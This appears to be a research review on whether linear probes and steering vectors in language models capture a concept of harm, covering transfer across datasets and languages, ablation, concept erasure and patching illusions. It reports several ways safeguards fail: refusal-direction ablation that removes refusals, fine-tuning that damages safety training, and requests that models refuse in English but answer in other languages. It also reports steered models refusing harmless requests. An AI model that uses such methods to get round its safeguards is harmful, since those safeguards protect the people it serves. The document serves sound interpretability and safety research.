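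Wang and colleagues blame the probes. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. But a model might work out that a prompt is harmful only because it was asked, so this doesn't show that the information is present when it processes an ordinary request. The four datasets also didn't include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where the wording is misleading.

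*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) offers more direct evidence that the training data can be at fault. The paper tests probes for detecting prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text that an AI agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath kept the same six models but added harmless examples to the probes' training data that closely matched the attacks. False alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection, and from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless text formatted like an injection. Since the models hadn't changed, their activations must already have contained enough information to distinguish these cases. However, the new data also improved a filter that used only the text, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had a concept of injection.

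### Ranking and the cut-off

Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Suppose harmful training prompts score 8 and harmless ones 2, so the researcher sets the cut-off at 5. In a new dataset with a different style, every score is 4 points lower, so harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones −2. The probe now misses every harmful prompt, although its AUROC is 1 because it still ranks them all above the harmless ones. Moving the cut-off to 1 would restore perfect accuracy.

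Tsatsos found a milder version of this with the probes he trained on XSTest. A cut-off that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The AUROC on OR-Bench was 0.67 to 0.84, so the probes still ranked prompts better than chance, but less well than on XSTest.

The same thing can happen when the model changes but the prompts stay the same. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fitted a probe to a model, fine-tuned the model on a few examples to damage its safety training, and applied the original probe again. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.892 to 0.997 for its main Llama tests. Accuracy at the old cut-off tended to be lower when the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of about 0.84 on these prompts, so the probe's ranking may partly reflect vocabulary.

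A shifted cut-off cannot fully explain the failures in Wang and colleagues' experiment. For Gemma-3-27b, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Each flagged Dolly prompt therefore scored above every HarmBench prompt. This means that at least 10.2% of the pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt were in the wrong order, so the AUROC was somewhere between 0 and 0.90. In six of the seven models, this probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so no cut-off would have separated the two datasets perfectly.

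Li, Yang and colleagues measured ranking directly. They trained linear probes on harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a contrast much like the one that caused the earlier probes' errors. They then tested the frozen probes on 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts from Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. The probes' AUROC was between 0.873 and 0.886 on four models, while a word-frequency classifier trained on the same data scored 0.607.

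Both classes of test prompt came from Aegis 2.0, so the probes could not succeed by recognising which collection a prompt belonged to. What they learned from HarmBench and Alpaca transferred much better than the text classifier's word weights. This is good evidence that harm probes can generalise beyond vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they detect harm itself. They could be detecting a hostile tone or a topic such as violence, which might be more common among the unsafe prompts in both the training and test data. The text classifier's score of 0.607 doesn't rule this out, because it measures how well word weights transfer, not how well the text of the Aegis prompts predicts their labels.

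More varied training data may also help. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 collections of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, leaving out one at a time for testing. The AUROC on the held-out collections was 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model, but only 0.74 for a Gemma model.

For Gemma, the ranking score rose to 0.93 when David and Fomin followed the prompt with an instruction to classify it. Asking for the label "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The weak transfer in Gemma therefore came partly from where and how they read the activations. They do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness, and the success of the meaningless labels justifies their caution.

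### Separating what is shared from what varies

A direction can also fail in a new setting because the model represents harm differently there. Suppose harm moves an activation by (1, 3) in a direct request and by (1, −3) in a role-play. The direction fitted to direct requests is (1, 3)/√10, and harmful role-plays score about 2.5 points lower along it than harmless ones. A direction that used only the first entry would work in both settings, because that entry rises with harm in each. The fitted direction's failure could still be misread as a sign that it had captured only a correlate of harm.

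Karlekar and colleagues designed a method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction or CARE, to deal with both causes of failure. The researcher labels each training prompt with its setting as well as its harmfulness. CARE then fits one shared direction, w₀, together with a second direction for each setting, w_z, at right angles to the shared one:

score = w₀·h + w_z·h + b

Here h is the activation and b is a constant. In the example, the shared direction would be (1, 0), and the extra directions would be (0, 1) for direct requests and (0, −1) for role-plays. For a prompt from an unknown setting, the researcher uses only the shared direction.

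They tested this on WildJailbreak, a dataset with direct prompts and adversarial ones, which disguise a request with role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation. In training, 95% of the harmful prompts were adversarial and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. The test data kept this link, removed it or reversed it. A probe that detected only style would be 95%, 50% and 5% accurate on the three versions. These are the results for Gemma-2B:

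| Probe | Link kept (%) | Link removed (%) | Link reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| CARE, both directions | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 |

The difference of means did worse than guessing when the link between style and harm was reversed, but far better than a pure style detector would, so it had probably captured a mixture of style and something closer to harm. The shared direction scored a few points lower on familiar data but stayed above 80% throughout. Gemma-2B's activations therefore contain a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in both styles, but the usual method did not find it.

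CARE was less successful with Qwen2.5-7B. With the link reversed, the shared direction was 44.5% accurate at one layer and 51.5% at another. That was about 20 to 30 percentage points better than the difference of means but no better than guessing.

The shared direction for Gemma-2B also transferred to another dataset, WildGuard, where it was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. To test unfamiliar kinds of harm, Karlekar and colleagues trained probes to detect toxic statements about eight demographic groups and evaluated them on statements about five others, including Muslims and Native Americans. The shared direction was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 combinations of group and probe setting.

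One way to check whether the extra directions carry part of the concept is to swap them between settings and measure the change in accuracy. In a test on artificial concepts planted in GPT-2's activations, swapping made almost no difference when only the shared direction mattered, and a large difference when the settings had conflicting directions.

CARE can remove only correlates whose link to harm changes across the settings a researcher has labelled. If harmful prompts are blunter than harmless ones in both direct requests and role-plays, the shared direction may still detect bluntness.

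### Harm across languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a prompt while keeping its meaning, so a direction that works in several languages cannot depend on particular English words. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They translated 100 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam and computed a difference of means for each language.

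At layer 11, the harm directions for the Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.95 with one another and about 0.90 with the English direction. A probe trained to identify the language was 99.6% accurate at layer 1 but only 40% accurate at layer 11, compared with 17% for guessing. The harm directions therefore agreed in a part of the network that carries relatively little information about language. Sarvam-30B often refuses a request in English but complies with the same request in another language, and Kompella and Mahajan conclude that a failure to detect harm does not explain this gap.

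The agreement between languages has limits, though. The difference between the two group averages was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a probe for harm was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. Each language also used translations of the same prompt pairs, so any difference in topic or tone between the malicious and harmless prompts was probably similar in every language. Directions that represented topic or tone instead of harm would therefore also have had high cosines.

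Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much weaker transfer to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, languages with relatively little training text. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the prompts and also rewrote harmful ones to suit the local culture. The researchers measured how much of the English difference between unsafe and safe prompts, r_en, reappeared in the other language's difference, r_ℓ:

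retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

This share equals the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. It was below 10% for almost every combination of model and language, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%. The share calculated from Kompella and Mahajan's figures is roughly 53% to 60% for the Indian languages. Sarvam-30B was designed for those languages, which may explain much of the contrast.

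A low retained share means that harmful Hausa prompts do not shift the model's activations along the English direction. The model could still represent harm in Hausa with a different direction. The result is evidence against a single direction for harm in all languages, which is what people usually mean by the model's concept of harm.

The choice of harmless prompts also affects this test. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy version, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard version used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The table gives the AUROC of the Qwen2.5-7B probes for some of the languages.

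| Language | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In the easy version, translation seems to barely affect harm detection, but in the hard version detection gets much worse in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. Results for a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, were similar. Poor translation does not seem to fully explain the losses. Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched the English originals about equally well when translated back, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Qwen also needs about eight tokens in a Telugu prompt for each word of the English original, which may make the meaning harder to recover from the last token.

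Even the hard version is easier than it looks, because Balani and Panda tested each probe on translations of its training prompts, so only the language was new. If the model gives a French sentence nearly the same activation as its English original, a probe that had memorised the English prompts would also do well in French. When Tsatsos kept whole types of XSTest prompt out of training, the highest AUROC in English was about 0.96, although on different models. The scores for French and Vietnamese may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to recognise the same sentence in two languages. Similarly, the low score for Amharic might reflect a general failure to connect Amharic with English, in which case it reveals little about harm in particular.

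### Correlates that transfer and concepts that fail

A direction that tracks only a correlate of harm will pass any test in which the correlation still holds. Benchmark writers tend to collect the same kinds of harmful request and phrase them as commands, so a direction that detected those topics or that phrasing could succeed on a dozen new datasets. Translated versions would have the same problem, because translation preserves both the topics and the commands. The number of new datasets matters less than whether they change the likely correlates. A high score on XSTest with unfamiliar types of prompt is stronger evidence that the direction represents harm than perfect scores on several pairings like AdvBench and Alpaca.

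Poor accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is also ambiguous, because a direction can capture a model's concept of harm and still disagree with a dataset's labels. Datasets define harm differently. XSTest labels a prompt by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it, while OR-Bench uses the verdicts of its own moderation process, so a direction that matched one definition perfectly would lose some accuracy on the other. A model can also misapply a good concept of harm, as a person might by not realising that honey is dangerous for a two-month-old baby. If a model makes that mistake, a low score for a question about how much honey to give would accurately reflect its internal state, which wrongly represents the request as harmless.

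## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in every dataset and language and still have no effect on the model's replies. To find out whether it has one, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Such experiments can answer three questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Does adding the direction change the model's behaviour?
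- Does removing the direction change it?
- Did the removal also remove the information, or does a copy remain elsewhere in the activations?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three internal values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x.

| Entry | Can a probe read x from it? | Output after adding 1 to it | Output after setting it to 0 |
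|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | x | x |
| h₂ | No | x + 2 | x |
| h₃ | Yes | x + 1 | 0 |

A probe can decode x equally well from h₁ and h₃, but the output does not depend on h₁. Steering h₂ changes the output most, but h₂ is always zero when the network runs normally. Only the removal test identifies h₃, which carries the signal from input to output.

### What successful steering shows

Adding a large enough multiple of a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. In the two-entry example, where the first entry tracks danger and the second tracks bluntness, suppose that later layers use only the first entry and the model declines a request when that entry is above 3. The model answers the average harmless prompt, (1, 1). Adding 4 times the harm direction, (0.6, 0.8), moves the prompt to (3.4, 4.2), and the model declines. Adding 21 times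 a direction that is nearly all bluntness, (0.1, 0.995), also makes the model decline, because it raises the first entry to 3.1.

A strong enough push along any direction will do this, unless the direction is exactly at right angles to the one that matters. A steady rise in refusals as the push grows doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the danger entry rises steadily in both. The strength of the push is more informative. A push of 21 is about five times the distance between the average harmful and harmless prompts along the bluntness direction, so it takes the activation far beyond where ordinary prompts lie.

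Random directions are a weak comparison for steering. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so raising the danger entry by 2 would take a push of about 128. Any direction correlated with danger will easily have a larger effect than that. A more useful test is to steer at the same strength along directions fitted to nuisances, such as bluntness, and see whether the harm direction has a larger effect.

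Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to illustrate what each kind of evidence supports. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks. A claim about one prompt, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a request that it answered, needs evidence about that prompt. An investigator who says that a model failed to recognise a particular request as dangerous is making this kind of claim, so an average over hundreds of prompts cannot establish it.

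Even an intervention that works within the normal range cannot show whether the direction represents harm or only a readiness to decline. Distinguishing the two requires a task in which they would lead to different replies, as in the reply-inversion experiment.

### Why a direction that reads well may steer badly

The best direction for a probe can differ from the best direction for steering, because a probe depends on how activations vary from prompt to prompt, while steering depends on how later layers use the changed activation. For example, suppose an activation is (harm + t, t), where t depends on the topic and varies widely. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels t and leaves harm, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Steering along this direction raises the first entry but also lowers the second, so it changes what the model represents about the topic. If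 t has the same average for harmful and harmless prompts, the difference of means points along (1, 0). This direction separates individual prompts less well, but steering along it changes harm without affecting t.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a continuous range of directions while holding the side effects of steering constant. The direction that detected a concept best was not the one that steered it best. According to the paper, earlier studies had found that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe, and that the two can detect a concept equally well but have different effects when used to intervene.

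Two directions can also be close together and still steer differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text, and fits probes to predict which one it follows. A single probe fitted to four kinds of conflict steered less well than the average of four separate probes, although the single probe and the average had a high cosine similarity. The conflicts that moved the activations furthest dominated the single probe, and it steered some of the others inefficiently.

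Some results suggest that what reveals a concept in an activation is almost entirely separate from what makes the model write the word for it. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares the activation entries whose signs reveal a concept with the entries that most directly drive the model to output words for it, and finds almost no overlap. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports something similar for mathematical concepts such as induction. Vectors that detect what a text is about do not make the model write the word, and a vector that does is a poor detector. Within a single chain of reasoning, it predicted the concept's first mention 64 tokens ahead with an AUROC of only 0.59. But producing the word "harm" is a much narrower effect than changing how a model treats a request, so a harm direction that doesn't make the model write the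 word could still influence refusals.

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked for the explanation in the later parts of the model. They studied dictionary features, the components an algorithm finds when it breaks activations into many sparse parts without using labels. Two such features were active on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass, and both seemed to represent green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the question asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

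They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and had it guess which feature in each group would steer the reply to a prompt. The score was the correct feature's place in Claude's ranking, where 0 means always first and 0.5 is chance. It was 0.457 when Claude saw only the text that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one connected to. Downstream connections help, but most of the difference between features remains unexplained. Goel and her co-authors expect the approach to work for any vector in the residual stream. For a harm direction, it would mean checking whether the direction feeds into parts of the model that determine how it responds, or only into parts that help it write about harmful subjects.

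A direction that detects harm can also be good at steering. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) fit vectors to detect concepts, including harmfulness, and use vectors obtained in the same way to steer Llama-3.1-8B. They need as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. Success at both doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

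### Removing the direction

Ablation seems to test more directly whether a model ordinarily uses a direction, because it removes a component that is already there. In an online forum post, one researcher compared using a direction to detect a behaviour, steer against it, and "silence" it by ablation. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The table shows whether ablation reduced each behaviour.

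| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2, refusal | No, it rose by 3 points | Yes |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No | No, at three of four checkpoints |

The author reports that all of these directions could steer the behaviour and detect it with an AUROC of at least 0.91, although the post also gives an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, for the Mistral difference of means. The proposed explanation is that a difference of means mixes the direction that matters with a correlate such as formality or sentence length. When the author removed the largest source of variation within each class and recomputed the direction, Gemma's 3-point rise in refusals became a 17-point fall. This is one person's result on two behaviours, and the author used the same data to choose the rule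 for when to apply this correction. It is still a warning that detection and steering can both succeed where ablation fails.

If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may not have been using that direction, but it could still have been using the information. Jiang's *Refit the Probe* explains why with an activation that contains the same fact twice, h = (y, y), where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the fitted probe uses only the first coordinate. Ablating its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new probe fitted to the ablated activations reads y perfectly from the second coordinate.

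The effect of the ablation depends on which copy later layers read. If they read the first coordinate, the model stops refusing harmful requests, even though the information is still there. If they read the second, the model behaves exactly as before, even though it depends completely on y. Neither result shows whether the model depends on the information, because the ablation did not remove it.

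The difference of means, the usual way to compute a harm direction, does better in this example. It is (1, 1)/√2, and ablating it removes both copies. More generally, ablating the difference of means gives the two groups the same average activation, and a linear probe then trained on the activations with the usual loss does no better than one that ignores the activations. LEACE, a 2023 method for erasing a concept from activations, uses this fact and changes the activations as little as possible.

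But the guarantee covers only the prompts used to compute the averages, at that layer and position. On new prompts, the two averages will still differ slightly after ablation, and a new probe can sometimes detect even a small difference if the activations hardly vary in that direction. Nonlinear information can also survive. And if a researcher ablates the direction only at the last token, attention in later layers can bring in information about harm from earlier tokens. So it is worth fitting a new probe after ablating a difference of means too, on prompts that weren't used to compute it.

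### Refitting and repeated erasure

Jiang applied this check to small sequence models trained on formal tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. A third task involves combining permutations. After Jiang ablated a single direction, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. On Dyck, the ablation could reduce a model's task accuracy by nearly a third even though a new probe read the nesting depth as accurately as before.

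Jiang used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the information itself. This method fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The removed directions span a subspace. Amnesic probing, a technique from 2021, deletes such a subspace and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Jiang adds a comparison with random subspaces of the same size, because deleting a hundred arbitrary directions can damage a model regardless of what they represent.

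The loss is relative to what the model could lose:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after erasure) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The table gives the results for two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks. A probe that guessed would have an accuracy of about 0.50 on Parity and 0.09 on Dyck.

| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Loss from erasure | Loss from random subspace |
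|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck | Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck | Mamba-130M | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

A relative loss of 0.71 would reduce a model's accuracy on Parity labels from 99% to about 64%. Ablating single directions had suggested that these models hardly used the information. The largest drop for Pythia at any layer was 3.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The Dyck results are harder to interpret because erasure removed a third of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random reduced Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42.

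The figures vary a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity across four runs. Erasure was also incomplete, with probes reaching chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the limit of 256 directions, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. More importantly, none of the tasks involves harm. A model fine-tuned only to track parity has to compute parity, so erasing it should have some effect. Many factors affect whether a chat model answers or declines, and harm may be only one of them.

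One run with a small Mamba model trained on Parity gives good evidence against use. Erasing 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, almost exactly chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. The model evidently didn't need linearly decodable information about parity at that layer.

Erasing everything that predicts the label can remove more than the concept itself. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, illustrate this with grammatical number. Suppose a text contains "walk" only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. One entry of the activation represents number, and another represents which verb it is. Removing the number entry leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing that information requires erasing the verb entry as well.

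If most of the dangerous requests in a dataset are about weapons, INLP will likewise remove directions for weapons along with any for harm. The model might then decline less often because it has lost information about the request's topic. Guerner et al. propose four conditions for a concept's subspace. The subspace should contain all the information about the concept, and the rest of the space should contain none, calculated as if the two parts varied independently. Removing the subspace should also preserve other information, and the subspace should contain nothing but the concept. By these measures, LEACE found a good one-dimensional subspace for the grammatical number of English verbs. The researchers could use one dimension to control whether a model wrote a singular or plural verb, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

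### The procedure for a harm direction

Applied to harm, the full test has five steps:

1. **Fit** a harm direction at one layer, using prompts from a matched set so that topic and phrasing do not predict the label.
2. **Ablate** it while the model runs, and record how often the model declines new harmful and harmless requests.
3. **Refit** a probe on the ablated activations. If it still detects harm, the result of step 2 does not show whether the model needs the information.
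4. **Erase repeatedly**, removing each new probe's direction until a fresh probe does no better than guessing on held-out prompts.
5. **Compare** the effect of deleting the whole subspace with the effect of deleting random subspaces of the same size.

Probes for topic, length and language should work about as well after step 4 as before, which is Harding's condition for attributing the change to harm. If they do, and refusals fall much further than after removing random subspaces, the model probably uses linearly decodable information about harm at that layer. If refusals don't change even though no probe can still find harm, the model probably doesn't need that information there. If probes still succeed when the researcher runs out of directions to remove, a null result doesn't show whether the model uses the information, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment with 55 harm directions.

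For the comparison to be valid, the probe has to read the same activations that the researcher alters. In Pythia, for example, the standard software returns the last layer's activations after an extra normalisation step, so a probe fitted to them and an ablation of that layer's output act on different vectors. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe may also miss the layer where the model is most sensitive to ablation. Jiang's probe for Pythia on Dyck was most accurate at layer 11, but ablating a single direction did the most damage at layer 7.

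Standardising the activations before fitting a probe can cause another problem. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale enlarges those on entries that hardly vary, so the direction may capture too little of the activation for its removal to have much effect. In pretrained Mamba, activations varied no more along the probe direction for Parity than along a random direction, so the tiny loss from ablating it (0.02%) was uninformative. Erasing the full subspace removed most of the same model's accuracy.

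### The subspace illusion

An intervention can also have exactly the expected effect for the wrong reason. Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another run of the model. To patch along a direction, a researcher gives the activation the score it had on the other input and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the three-entry network with x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). Patching in the score from a run with x = 5 along h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, but because the patch raised h₂ from 0 to 2.

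This direction combines h₁, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂, which can affect the output but never varies. Patching along the direction turns variation in h₁ into a change in h₂, which affects the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Ablation doesn't reveal it either, because removing the direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0, the same as removing h₃. A direction can therefore work as a probe and a steering vector, and pass an ablation test, even if the network doesn't produce its output through it.

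Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to". The model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and researchers had already worked out most of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction representing which name comes first, by optimising the effect of patching along it. They measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model tends to give the wrong name a higher probability.

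| What they patched | Direction in a feed-forward layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction, without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The disconnected part is whatever the layer's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 entries to 768, so at least three-quarters of the space has no effect on anything later. In the feed-forward layer, most of the patch's effect depended on this part, and patching the entire activation slightly helped the model instead of confusing it. Similar directions existed even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without the disconnected part, and the researchers consider it a faithful representation.

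Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They say that these are facts about how networks distribute information, and that the test can make a sound direction look bad. In the three-entry network, part of the h₃ direction has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the supposedly illusory direction, so the sound one looks worse.

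These numbers depend on keeping the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, it gives the full output of 5 in both cases. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the three entries can make the directions swap roles. They argue that the boundaries between components are meaningful in a real model, and that it is unlikely that every unused feed-forward layer contains hidden representations that cancel out.

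Wu and colleagues also doubt that there was much of an effect to explain. Patching along the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer only 4% of the time. A log-odds measure can make the effect look larger, since lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as removing half of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the odds substantially can matter without changing the answer by itself. In another experiment, they fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

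Both groups agree about the residual stream, where researchers usually fit harm directions. Each found that a direction there changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases. The way researchers compute harm directions also lowers the risk of an illusory result. A difference of means depends only on labels and activations, whereas the illusory directions came from a search for whatever changed the output. Someone who tries hundreds of layers and directions and keeps the one that most affects refusals is also searching this way, and should confirm the effect on new prompts.

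### How much mapping causal abstraction allows

Patching along one direction is a simple case of a more general approach called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "work out whether the request is harmful, and decline if it is", and maps each of the algorithm's variables to the part of the model's activations thought to hold it. The researcher then takes the value of "harmful" from one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps in which the model's reply matches the algorithm's prediction.

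Unlike a probe, this method measures what the model does. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that it establishes almost nothing if the mapping can take any form. Under the paper's assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the task, some mapping makes them match. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output. The activations then identify the input completely, so a flexible enough mapping can do all the algorithm's work itself by looking up the value the algorithm would compute and then choosing an activation that gives the required output.

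The experiments used a neural network as the mapping and tested language models on the task with two names. The mapping reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that were too small to solve the task. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would conclude that all these models contained the algorithm.

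Under the theorem, a suitable mapping exists, but it may not be learnable from limited data. The flexible mapping failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Linear mappings also followed the model's real ability much more closely during training, though their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear mappings when there is reason to think the model represents the variable linearly, but they offer no general rule for how complex a mapping to allow. There is a similar dispute over how powerful a probe should be.

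A harm direction is about as simple as a mapping can be, so the theorem doesn't directly threaten it. Assuming linearity also has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model with a nonlinear representation of a causal variable, although some features needed more than one dimension. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can mislead too, because some of them join unrelated features into a route that imitates the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

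A direction fitted to harm might change refusals through an unrelated feature, such as the topic or language of the request. To check for this, a researcher can fit the direction on some topics and swap scores along it between prompts on others. The swap should change whether the model refuses without changing its other behaviour, such as the language of its reply or the topic it identifies in the request. Trying more than one kind of intervention helps, because different causal methods can give conflicting results for the same safety probe.

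## The case for a harm direction separate from refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of 13 open chat models has one direction that controls whether the model declines a request. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Many people mistook the refusal direction for a representation of harmfulness. The two are easy to confuse because the direction comes from prompts labelled harmful and harmless, and chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful ones and answer nearly all of the others, so the labels also sort the prompts by whether the model refuses. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a forum experiment on bombs and candles, started from this reading of the 2024 result, taking one direction to correspond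 to the harmfulness of a text.

Arditi and colleagues did not claim that the refusal direction represents harm. They named it for what it does, and wrote that it might represent harm, danger or nothing with a simple description. One of their examples shows why it is hard to tell. When they added the direction, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model start a refusal, which the model then completed with a plausible reason.

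### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a harm direction distinct from this one by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input. These positions differ because a chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds fixed marker tokens after the request. The model has read the full request by both positions. But when the researchers deleted the markers, the models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that refusal forms while the model processes the markers.

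Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues also collected prompts on which the model did the opposite. They used plain requests, without jailbreak wording, in four groups: harmful requests the model refused, harmless ones it answered, harmful ones it answered, and harmless ones it refused. The first two groups, on which the model behaved as intended, each formed a cluster of activations. The researchers then measured which cluster the other two groups were closer to at each layer.

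| Mismatched group | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last marker token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

Activations at the end of the request therefore tend to group by harm, while those at the end of the markers tend to group by whether the model refuses. The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, but the last request token was the only one where both mismatched groups clustered with the requests that matched them in harm in every model tested.

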